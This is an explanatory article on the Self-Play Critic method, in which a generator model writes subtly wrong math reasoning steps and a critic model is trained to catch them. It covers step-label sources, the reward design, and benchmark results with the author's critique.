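# Self-Play Critic (SPC): training a model to find wrong reasoning steps by pitting it against a model that makes them

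## Why models are trained to check reasoning step by step

Self-Play Critic (SPC) trains a language model to check mathematical reasoning for mistakes, one step at a time. It pits two models against each other. A "sneaky generator" turns correct steps into subtly wrong ones, and a critic tries to catch them. Eight researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Tencent, Tsinghua University and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi first described the method in *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. They later presented it in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

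Chen and colleagues' public code repository contains the training and evaluation scripts, the training data, the three sets of test steps, and two versions of the critic. The versions are from before the game began (round 0) and after two rounds (round 2). The repository lists no weights for the sneaky generator. Others can therefore test the critic or retrain it from round 0 on the supplied data, but they would have to build a new sneaky generator before playing the game again.

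### Right answers, wrong steps

Language models solve mathematical problems better when they write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working the chain of thought. To check it, they cut it into steps, often at the line breaks, and judge each step given the problem and the steps before it (the partial solution). Suppose that 16 of the 64 pupils in a school year walk to school, and the question is what fraction do not. A model might write:

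1. The fraction who walk is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4.
3. So 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 of the pupils do not walk.

The second step is wrong, although it happens to give the right answer. Crossing out a shared digit is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. Doing the same to 15/54 would give 1/4, but 15/54 equals 5/18.

Models fairly often reach the right answer despite a wrong step in their reasoning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts look for the first wrong step in solutions from twelve open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step when the problem came from grade school, and 51.8% did when it came from the hardest olympiad-level set. Newer models seem to do better. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave three frontier models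 79 very hard physics questions and got 154 solutions with the right answer, of which 24 contained an error. Most of these errors did little damage, because the model repaired them later, they concerned a side remark, or the answer would have been the same anyway. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down, and it argued "down" because the amplitude fell, which is a different quantity. Progress explains only part of the gap between the two studies' error rates, because Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error and Yeadon and colleagues do not.

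A program that compares final answers with an answer key would pass all of these solutions. This is called outcome checking, and it takes almost no work. Process checking judges the steps themselves. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two as training methods, using grade-school word problems. Both led to similar error rates on final answers. Models that learned from final answers alone were wrong on 23.5% of problems, and models that learned to imitate full human solutions were wrong on 22.3%. But even when its final answer was correct, the best model that had learned only from final answers had a wrong step in 12.4% of its solutions, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with feedback on steps. These figures are rough, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if two human raters must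 both see an error and 22.8% if one is enough.

On harder problems, step feedback also improves final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained one checker on step labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of 100 attempted solutions to each question from recent school and competition exams. The step-trained checker picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, and the answer-trained one 63.8%. The two had different training sets, but the step-trained checker also did better in a smaller experiment where both were trained on the same solutions.

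A model that checks a solution against an answer key seems mostly to compare answers, not examine the steps. When Yeadon and colleagues told eight models the correct answer, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions that had ended on a wrong answer. They flagged slightly fewer of the solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, a change within the range of chance. The team then told seven of the models that the wrong answers were correct. Those models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the wrong-answer solutions than they had with the true key, even though the reasoning was the same. SPC's critic gets no answer key, so it at least can't rely on this comparison.

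### Scores and written verdicts

Two kinds of model do process checking. A process reward model gives each step a score, usually without explanation. Lightman and colleagues trained one to predict, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, which is convenient for ranking a hundred attempts. But a low score for a step doesn't show what is wrong with it.

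In SPC, a critic writes a short analysis of the latest step and then labels that step correct or incorrect. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) groups such critics with other "generative verifiers", models that write out an analysis before they judge. Writing the analysis takes extra computation, and the analysis can be mistaken, but a reader can follow the objection and decide whether it holds. Before SPC, there was also some evidence that critics were more promising than process reward models. Zheng and colleagues found that general-purpose models asked to criticise a solution did better on harder problems than the process reward models available at the time.

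Readable objections matter most when people cannot check the work alone. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at the task being supervised. A strong model may produce proofs, plans or code that no available person can fully verify. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues for using critique because giving useful feedback on a piece of work is often easier than judging the complete answer. Trained critics are one proposed aid, but results so far are mixed. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), model-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, but critics also invented problems. In another study reviewed there, which tested four kinds of oversight game, overseers succeeded less often as the system they watched grew stronger.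 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

### The shortage of step labels

Training either kind of checker usually requires many steps already reliably labelled "correct" or "incorrect". Answer keys cover only final answers, so the steps have to be labelled separately. Two ways of doing this shaped the field before SPC.

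One way to get labels for individual reasoning steps is to pay people to write them. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI showed human labellers solutions to competition problems and had them mark each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Every solution came from a single model built on GPT-4, so a checker trained on PRM800K sees only that model's errors and may not recognise those of a different or later model.

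Since labels were expensive, the team chose to label solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current best checker still rated highly. Smaller experiments with a model as the labeller suggested that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as labelling at random. SPC is based on a similar idea, that the most useful errors for training a checker are the ones that fool it. SPC trains a model to make such errors, whereas Lightman and colleagues had to wait for them to turn up.

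Human labelling is expensive, and it also gets harder on difficult problems, where it would be most useful. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and found them hesitant on olympiad problems, even though they only had to find the first error in someone else's solution. The team gave them reference solutions but still discarded about 30% of the material because they could not get three annotators out of at most five to agree. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but 43% of the time on which step went wrong first. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) still counts human labels as the high-fidelity source for checking other labels, but that fidelity has limits on hard problems.

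The second way was to have a model label the steps by trial. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took a solution up to the end of the step being labelled, had a model finish it eight times from there, and compared the final answers with the answer key. Under hard estimation, the step counts as good if at least one of the eight attempts reaches the right answer. Under soft estimation, its label is the share that do, so three successes out of eight give 3/8. The team labelled around 440,000 solutions this way without a person checking any step. The method uses a lot of computing, though. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that labelling nearly a million steps, with eight completions each, took about 23,040 hours on A100 chips, a type of processor common in data centres.

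Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so these labels can be wrong about whether the step itself is correct. They acknowledge that this definition introduces some noise. In the pupils' example, any competent model will continue from "which leaves 1/4" to 3/4, so the bogus cancellation would get full marks. A wrong step may also get a good label because the model notices the mistake and corrects it. On a hard problem, a correct step can get a bad label because the model that completes the solution isn't able to finish it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the correctness of a step, which is a fact about that step, from what the completions estimate, which is how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from there.

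Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the noise in hard-estimation labels by comparing them with human labels from PRM800K. The labels matched the human ones between 61% and 67% of the time, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions. Larger models helped little. Among the general-purpose models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters both scored 61%, and the one with 32 billion scored 63%. This makes sense, since a stronger model reaches the correct answer more often from good steps but also more often from bad ones.

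Problems with the labels carry over to the models trained on them. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model once on the Math-Shepherd data and once on PRM800K, then tested both on ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the model trained on PRM800K located the error in 38.2% of cases, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd did so in 3.8%, despite having more training examples. This is roughly what one should expect from labels based on where a step leads, because every step in these solutions, including the wrong one, led to the right answer.

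Neither method is still the state of the art. Zhang and colleagues themselves kept only the solutions where the completions and a second model, acting as judge, agreed on where the error was. This subset, about 40% of the data, trained a much better checker than the full set had. Later work gets step labels from formal verification tools, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither step labels nor answer keys. It places the words for "correct" and "incorrect" after the steps of several solutions at once and measures the probability a language model assigns to each placement. These scores provide the training signal for a process reward model. Labels are therefore less of a bottleneck at the end of 2026 than when SPC appeared, although *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* still opens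 with their cost.

### Examples, rewards and opponents

SPC combines three standard kinds of training to get around the shortage. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned language and adjusts it using example inputs paired with finished outputs, so that those outputs become more probable. For a critic, the input is a problem, a partial solution and the latest step, and the output is a good critique of that step, which someone has to supply.

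Reinforcement learning removes that requirement. The model writes its own outputs, each output receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. This only takes a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. For a critic that writes "incorrect", that again means knowing whether the step was incorrect.

Self-play gets the material for such training from a game in which a model competes against a copy of itself or a rival that trains alongside it. Programs for draughts, backgammon and Go learned this way. Self-play is attractive because the opponent keeps supplying new positions, which get harder as it improves. The rules of Go determine who has won, but mathematical reasoning has no equivalent rules for judging single steps. SPC instead uses a method from the Math-Shepherd tradition. It has a solver complete the solution from both the original step and the rewritten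 one, and checks whether the rewrite makes the success rate collapse.

Chen and colleagues say SPC eliminates the need for manual step labels. The game itself doesn't need them, but before it began, the team trained the round 0 critic to write critiques using examples they had filtered against the human labels in PRM800K.

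## How the generator and the critic are trained

The generator and the critic in SPC both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues first trained each copy on worked examples of its job. Then they had the two play against each other and used the outcomes to train both further.

The paper illustrates the game with the problem of writing the binary number 1011001 in base 4. A solver splits the digits into pairs from the right (1, 01, 10, 01), turns each group into one base-4 digit (1, 1, 2, 1) and combines these into 1121. The sneaky generator rewrites the combining step so that it gives 11121. The wrong answer has only one extra 1, but it equals 345 in decimal instead of 89.

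### Learning the two jobs from examples

For many partial solutions, PRM800K contains both a correct and an incorrect next step. The team gave such pairs to GPT-4 and asked it to describe how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. GPT-4 had to explain the correct step, choose one of five error types and work out the error in detail, but write as if it had not seen the incorrect step. The five types are logical errors, calculation errors, misread conditions, wrong rules or formulas, and wrong approaches. This gave about 13,000 examples. The generator's training input leaves out the incorrect step, so the generator has to learn to invent one. In the base-4 problem, it chooses a calculation error, plans to introduce it while joining the digits, and then writes the incorrect step.

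To make training examples for the critic, the team started with critiques written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes a long chain of thought before answering, and such models tend to be better critics than ordinary chat models. But its critiques were rambling and often reached no clear verdict, so the team had GPT-4o shorten each one to a summary of the partial solution, a brief critique of the latest step, and a verdict. The verdict has to come after the analysis. The team kept only critiques whose verdict agreed with the human label in PRM800K. That left about 21,800, of which 9,400 were about correct steps and 12,400 about incorrect ones.

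Supervised fine-tuning then trained both copies to make the example outputs more likely by minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the example output, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that output. This produced the round 0 generator and the round 0 critic.

The generator depends on human step labels as much as the critic does, because its examples are built on pairs of steps that people had marked correct and incorrect. The critic learned from more human-filtered examples (21,800) than it later got from the game (13,200). The experiments in *SPC* don't test whether the game would work without this preparation.

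The game also needs problems with known final answers, because the team uses the answer key to choose problems, find successful solutions and test the rewritten steps. SPC is therefore best seen as a way to get more use out of existing step labels when the final answers are also known.

### Testing whether a rewritten step is wrong

The problems for the game come from the training part of PRM800K. The solvers are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each solver attempts every problem four times, and the team drops the problems that solver never gets right. Problems it solves once or twice count as medium and make up about 90% of the data. Only about 10% are easier problems, because the solver has little left to learn from them. The solver then writes 16 solutions to each medium problem. From every solution with the right final answer, the team picks one step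 at random and gives it to the generator to rewrite.

To check that the rewritten step is really wrong, the solver that wrote the solution completes it $N$ times from the original step and $N$ times from the rewritten one. The team keeps the pair if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the rewritten step do. Using another language model as the judge would bring in that model's biases, and using people would take too much labour. In the base-4 problem, little work remains after the combining step, so a solver that starts from 11121 will usually report 11121. But if even one attempt removes the extra digit and answers 1121, the team discards the pair.

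The test improves on the hard labels that Wang and colleagues used in *Math-Shepherd*, which can mark a correct step as wrong just because the solver can't finish the problem. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, label human-annotated solutions with eight completions per step. When a model placed the first error too early, it was mostly on a problem that the model rarely solved. SPC's 75% condition guards against this by first checking that the solver can usually finish from the correct step.

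Zhang and colleagues' results also give some support for requiring every completion from the rewritten step to fail. They trained process reward models on labels from eight completions and compared cutoffs for calling a step wrong. The best rule was to call a step wrong only if all eight failed, and results got worse as fewer failures were required.

The test can still go wrong by chance. Suppose the generator makes a harmless change, such as a new wording, and the solver's chance of success from either version is $p$. Chen and colleagues don't state $N$, so take $N = 4$ as an illustration. The original version must then succeed at least three times out of four, and the rewritten one must fail four times:

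$$\left[4p^3(1-p) + p^4\right] \times (1-p)^4$$

For a problem that the solver gets right half the time, this is 5/16 × 1/16, or about 2%. It peaks at 2.3%, when the success rate is around 40%. With $N = 8$ and a success rate of one half, it falls to about 0.06%. Flukes are therefore a minor problem unless most rewrites are harmless. If 80 out of 100 rewrites were harmless and the other 20 were real errors that all passed, a 2% fluke rate would mean that fewer than two of the roughly 22 steps labelled wrong were harmless.

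More worryingly, a step can be true and still ruin the solution. It might leave out something the solver needs, or start on an approach that the solver can't finish. All the completions then fail even though the step is true, and the critic learns to call it incorrect. More completions don't help, because the failures aren't due to chance. One of the generator's five error types, the wrong approach, seems especially likely to produce such steps.

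The original steps have a similar problem. The team assumes they are correct because they come from successful solutions, but a wrong step can pass the 75% condition if it doesn't make the final answer wrong. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, for example, is invalid but would pass easily. If the critic were given that step as a correct example, it would be penalized for calling it wrong.

*SPC* reports no human check of how many steps end up with the wrong label. The closest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who checked the older method by labelling 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. They found that its hard labels, with four completions, were right 86% of the time. Accuracy is probably lower on harder problems. SPC's test is stricter, so its labels are probably more accurate, but it's hard to say by how much.

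A strict test discards many real errors. If the solver recovers from a particular error in one attempt out of ten, all $N$ completions fail with probability $0.9^N$, which is 66% for four completions, 43% for eight and 19% for sixteen. A larger $N$ therefore makes it less likely that all the completions fail by chance, but it also discards more of the errors that a solver can sometimes repair.

Solvers do repair errors, and stronger ones probably do it more. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tests this with a separate model that damages the beginning of a solution, for example by changing 1.5 to 15. The original model then finishes the solution. In an example from *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash receives a partial solution with the wrong value for "$7 less than $40". It calls the value a typo, recomputes it as $33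 and reaches the right answer. With a solver like that, SPC's test would reject this rewrite, although the step is plainly wrong.

Almost all the incorrect steps in the game make solvers with 7 to 32 billion parameters less likely to reach the right answer. This is reasonable if the aim is to help those solvers, but it leaves out wrong steps that don't harm the final answer, which can't be detected by checking against an answer key. The critic may have seen some of these in its human-labelled examples, since the people who labelled PRM800K judged the steps themselves, but the game doesn't train it on them any further.

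### Rewards for each side

The critic receives a valid sneaky step, together with the problem and the partial solution. If the critic labels the step incorrect, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic accepts the step, the rewards are reversed. In the base-4 example, the critic gets +1 because it points out that the digits should combine to 1121 and labels the step incorrect.

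The generator also gets −1 when its step fails the validity test, because it could otherwise fool the critic by writing correct steps. Each round supplies 6,000 steps for training the generator, split equally among steps that failed the test, steps that passed but the critic caught, and steps that passed and fooled the critic. Leaving out the steps that failed the test made the generator worse at producing real errors.

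Training the critic requires a similar safeguard. If the data contained only wrong steps, the critic could win every time by answering "incorrect". The team therefore mixes in correct steps from successful solutions, and the critic gets +1 for accepting one and −1 for rejecting it. They then balance the data so that half the critiques have the right verdict and half have the wrong one.

For each valid sneaky step, the team samples four critiques from the critic. If some catch the error and others miss it, a good and a bad critique of that step can go into the training data as a pair. Both critiques respond to the same input, so the difference in reward comes from what the critic wrote, not from one step being easier than another. Training with these pairs worked better than training without them. Steps on which all four critiques agree can't supply a pair.

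The reward depends only on the verdict. A critique of the 11121 step that wrongly objected to the grouping of the binary digits and then concluded "incorrect" would earn the same +1 as one that found the extra digit. The critic learned to write sensible explanations from its supervised examples, and the game does not directly reward better ones. A rising score in the game therefore shows that the verdicts are improving, but readers who rely on the explanations would need separate evidence of their quality.

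### From rewards to new parameters

The team uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the models first play a large batch of games and then train on the stored results. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the same approach in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, for a word game in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word. They chose it because generating new text after every small update is very slow. There is even more reason to avoid this in SPC, because checking whether each new sneaky step is valid takes $2N$ completions.

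Chen and colleagues update each model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)} \cdot \hat{A}(x,y) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the stored games. For the critic, $x$ is the problem, the partial solution and the step, and $y$ is the critique. For the generator, $x$ contains the original step and $y$ is its plan plus the rewritten step.

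The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, is the change in the parameters that would make the output $y$ more likely. Training applies this change if the advantage $\hat{A}$ is positive and reverses it, making $y$ less likely, if $\hat{A}$ is negative. The larger the advantage is in magnitude, the larger the change.

The fraction in front is called the importance ratio. The stored outputs came from an older version of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which assigns different probabilities to outputs than the model now in training, $\pi_\theta$. If the older version wrote a certain critique with probability 0.02 and the current one would write it with probability 0.03, the ratio is 1.5, and the critique gets 1.5 times the weight. With this correction, training can use old games in place of new ones played by the current model.

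The advantage is

$$\hat{A} = R - b - \beta\,\text{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

where $R$ is the reward of +1 or −1. The baseline $b$ is the average reward over all samples, so an output has to do better than average to be reinforced. Half of the critic's samples have a reward of +1 and half have −1, which makes its baseline 0 and its advantages +1 and −1. Only a third of the generator's samples are wins, so its baseline is

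$$b = \tfrac{1}{3}(+1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

A win then has an advantage of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and a loss has −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, before the last term. Each win counts twice as much as each loss, which makes up for there being half as many wins as losses. The generator gets the same penalty for a harmless rewrite as for a real error that the critic caught, even though the second is closer to what the team wants.

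The last term keeps the current model from drifting too far from the initial model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The weight $\beta$ is 0.1, so a divergence of 1 would lower the advantage by 0.1. The team also adds the supervised loss from the first stage, with a weight of 0.15, to keep training stable. Both terms keep the players close to what they learned from the examples, which is another way the human labels continue to influence them during the game.

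### Who plays whom

The game ran for two rounds, and the second did not pair the winners of the first or the newest models.

| Round | Generator | Critic | New critic samples | New generator samples | Training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round 0 | Round 0 | 6,400 | 6,000 | Round 0 models, on round 1 data |
| 2 | Round 1 | Round 0 | 6,800 | 6,000 | Round 0 models again, on data from both rounds |

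The round 1 generator faced the round 0 critic because the round 1 critic was too good for it. A critic that catches nearly every error makes few mistakes to learn from, and training on these one-sided games made the critic worse. Chen and colleagues compare this to chess players, who improve most against opponents of about their own strength.

After the second round, the team merged the data and retrained the round 0 models to produce the final ones, using 13,200 samples for the critic and 12,000 for the generator. The round 1 critic contributed neither its parameters nor its critiques to the final critic.

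This also slightly simplifies the math for the critic. Training starts from the round 0 critic, which wrote all of the stored critiques, so every importance ratio begins at 1. The generator's ratios don't all begin at 1, because half of its data came from the round 1 generator.

Under this schedule, SPC's generators and critics adapt to each other less than the term self-play suggests. In the word game of Cheng and colleagues, a single model plays both sides, so any improvement to one player also changes its opponent. In SPC, both generators trained only on games against the round 0 critic, so the final critic never trained against a generator that had been trained to get errors past an improved critic.

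## What the trained critic achieves

The final critic correctly judges about 78% of reasoning steps from ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, gets 63% right when only prompted to act as a critic. Slightly more than half of the improvement comes from training on supervised examples, and the rest comes from self-play.

### The test

Chen and colleagues built three test sets, each with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. They don't give the critic anything that came after the step it judges.

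The largest set has 3,400 steps from ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' collection of expert-checked solutions. The wrong steps are the first errors in faulty solutions, and the correct ones are random steps from correct solutions. But Zheng and colleagues count only 1,179 error-free solutions, so at least 521 of the 1,700 correct steps must have come from elsewhere. Steps before an error would be a harmless source, but the paper doesn't explain the choice.

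The second set has 1,341 pairs of correct and wrong next steps from the test part of PRM800K. This set most resembles the critic's supervised examples.

The third set is the hardest. Chen and colleagues took its 1,542 steps from the mathematical problems in DeltaBench. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which is built from the long chains of thought of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. These chains average about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and often include false starts and second thoughts. SPC's training used only short solutions, so DeltaBench tests whether the critic's skill carries over to long ones.

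The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps that the critic accepts and the share of wrong steps that it flags. A critic that always answers "incorrect" scores 50%, and so does one that guesses at random.

These scores are not comparable with the official ProcessBench scores in other papers. In the official test, a model reads the whole solution and must name the first wrong step or declare that there is none, which is much harder than judging a single step. If a critic judges each step correctly 80% of the time, independently, it has only a 26% chance of getting six verdicts in a row right, as it must to locate an error in the sixth step. The official F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 62.8 on Chen and colleagues' version and 32.6 on the official one.

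| Balanced accuracy (%) | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Process reward models* | | | |
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 62.1 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| *Prompted models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 69.3 | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
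| *SPC* | | | |
| Round 0 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| Round 1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Round 2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

The final critic scores highest on all three test sets, but it beats the next best model by only 2.0 to 2.5 points. Given the number of test steps, the scores have a standard error of roughly 0.7 points on ProcessBench and 1.2 on DeltaBench. The lead is probably real on ProcessBench but could be due to chance on DeltaBench.

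On ProcessBench, the trained critic scores highest, followed by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model that wrote the first drafts of the critic's supervised examples. The round 0 critic scored 4.4 points below that model, and self-play then moved the critic ahead.

### Where the gain came from

The critic's score on ProcessBench rose by 14.9 points in total. Supervised training raised it from 62.8 to 70.8, the first round of self-play raised it to 76.8, and the second raised it to 77.7.

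The errors in round 1 came from the round 0 generator, which had not yet trained on any game. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of machine-made errors could therefore explain 6.0 of the 6.9 points that the game added on ProcessBench, without an adapting opponent. Round 2 was the first in which the critic's data included errors from a generator that had learned from playing. That round added only 0.9 points on ProcessBench, which could be due to chance, but it added 3.0 on PRM800K and 1.7 on DeltaBench.

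Even these later gains may not come from the better opponent, because the final critic also trained on about twice as much data as the round 1 critic. The natural control would be to train on a second batch of the same size from the round 0 generator. Chen and colleagues report no such run, so their results can't show how much an adapting opponent helps. I think this is the most important gap in the evidence, since the adapting opponent distinguishes the method from ordinary training on synthetic errors.

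The experiments show that some details of the game matter. When Chen and colleagues trained a round 1 critic without pairs of good and bad critiques of the same step, it scored 75.0 instead of 76.8. In the unbalanced version of round 2, the round 1 generator played the round 1 critic and won only 13.2% of the games, compared with 32.5% against the round 0 critic. The critic trained on the results scored 72.0, losing most of the gain from round 1.

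Chen and colleagues blame the drop on the one-sided games, which is plausible, but the two versions of round 2 also differ in which critic wrote the critiques. The round 0 critic wrote all of them in the successful version, while the round 1 critic wrote the new ones in the failed version. The drop might come from mixing critiques from the two critics, and one run of each version isn't enough to tell.

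The generator improved too. The team tested how often its rewrites made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fail, and how often the successful ones then got past a critic:

| Generator | Valid sneaky steps, % of rewrites | Win rate against round 0 critic (%) | Win rate against round 1 critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 12.1 |
| Round 1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 13.2 |
| Round 2 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 14.8 |
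| Round 1, no reward from the solver | 12.1 | 19.6 | 8.7 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all rewrites that both ruin the solution and fool the round 0 critic. It rises from 4.4% to 10.2% over the two rounds. In the second round, the generator improved mostly at making real errors rather than at hiding them. When the training data leaves out rewrites that failed to hurt the solver (last row), the generator's share of valid steps falls to 12.1%, well below where it started.

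The table has no column for the final critic, because Chen and colleagues don't report how often any generator beats it. So we don't know how much the critic could still have improved with more rounds of self-play.

### Misses and false alarms

On DeltaBench, the final critic flagged 52.8% of the wrong steps, down from 64.0% for the round 0 critic. Its score still rose because the score averages recall on wrong and correct steps, and the final critic accepted 68.2% of the correct steps, up from 45.9%.

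The critic became better at telling wrong steps from correct ones, as well as more lenient. At round 0, it flagged wrong steps 10 percentage points more often than correct ones, and by round 2 the gap was 21 points. A flag from the final critic is therefore better evidence of an error. But the final critic misses nearly half of the errors in long chains of thought, and someone who worries more about missed errors than false alarms might prefer the round 0 version.

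On PRM800K, recall rose from 67.8% to 74.8% on correct steps and from 74.2% to 76.9% on wrong ones. The critic was unstable in between. After round 1, it flagged steps as wrong much more often on PRM800K, accepting only 59.4% of correct steps and catching 86.1% of wrong ones, but it flagged them less often on DeltaBench. Training seems to change how readily the critic flags steps as wrong, in ways that depend on the material.

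The baselines are often much less balanced than the critic. On DeltaBench, the process reward model trained on PRM800K accepts 90.1% of correct steps but catches only 26.8% of wrong ones, and Math-Shepherd rejects nearly everything. Chen and colleagues treat the critic's better balance as an advantage. But a process reward model gives scores, so its user can move the cutoff to trade one kind of mistake for the other. These models therefore do worse in the comparison partly because their cutoff is badly placed.

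Half of the steps in the test sets are wrong, which is rarely true in practice. Take a solution of 20 steps with one error, and apply the final critic's recalls from PRM800K:

- It flags the wrong step with probability 0.769, so it makes about 0.77 correct detections per solution.
- It wrongly flags 25.2% of the 19 correct steps, which is about 4.8 false alarms.

Only about one flag in seven is then right, so a single flag doesn't prove there is a mistake. A completely correct solution of 20 steps would almost never get through without a flag (0.3% of the time, if the verdicts are independent). But a person who checks every flagged step reads 28% of the solution and finds the error 77% of the time, whereas checking the same number of steps at random would find it 28% of the time.

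### Guiding a solver

False alarms do less harm when a program uses the critic's verdicts, because rejecting a good step usually just means writing another one. Chen and colleagues use the critic to guide a solver while it works. The solver writes one step, and the critic judges it. If the verdict is "correct", the solver goes on to the next step. Otherwise it writes the step again, up to five times, before moving on regardless.

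The team tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder American school competition. They also combined it with self-consistency, which samples several solutions (here five) and takes the most common final answer. The process reward model in the table is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the stronger of the two they tried.

| Problems solved (%) | Solver alone | SPC | Vote of 5 | Vote of 5 + process reward model | Vote of 5 + SPC |
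|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MATH500* | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 78.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| *AIME 2024* | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 14.4 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.8 | 52.6 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

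On MATH500, the critic helped all three solvers. The result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the most interesting for oversight, because a 7-billion-parameter critic raised the score of a solver more than four times its size from 78.0% to 83.0%. However, the conditions were favourable, because the critic had trained on steps from three solvers, including this one, and on problems from the same collection as MATH500.

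The AIME results are much weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Chen and colleagues highlight that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reaches 23.3% with voting and SPC, against 16.7% with voting and the process reward model, which is a difference of 7 problems to 5. For the distilled R1 model, the two methods tie at 22 problems, and SPC without voting did not help (52.6% against 53.8%). This lack of improvement is not very surprising, because the solver writes long chains of thought, where the critic missed nearly half of the errors.

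Chen and colleagues also did not match compute across the voting methods. Each method uses five final solutions, but a guided solution can take up to five attempts at every step, plus a written critique of each attempt, so five guided solutions take much more compute than five ordinary ones. On MATH500, voting over five ordinary solutions does about as well as one guided solution. On AIME, voting does far better for the distilled R1 model. Voting over more ordinary solutions might close some of the remaining gap.

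The guided search also uses only the critic's verdict. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the solver writes the step again without reading the objection. A later experiment suggests that reading it could help. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues had a model retry 877 solutions in which a panel of models had found defects. The model got 71.2% right when told only which steps were at fault, and 76.2% when also given the diagnosis and its severity.

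### Step checking since early 2025

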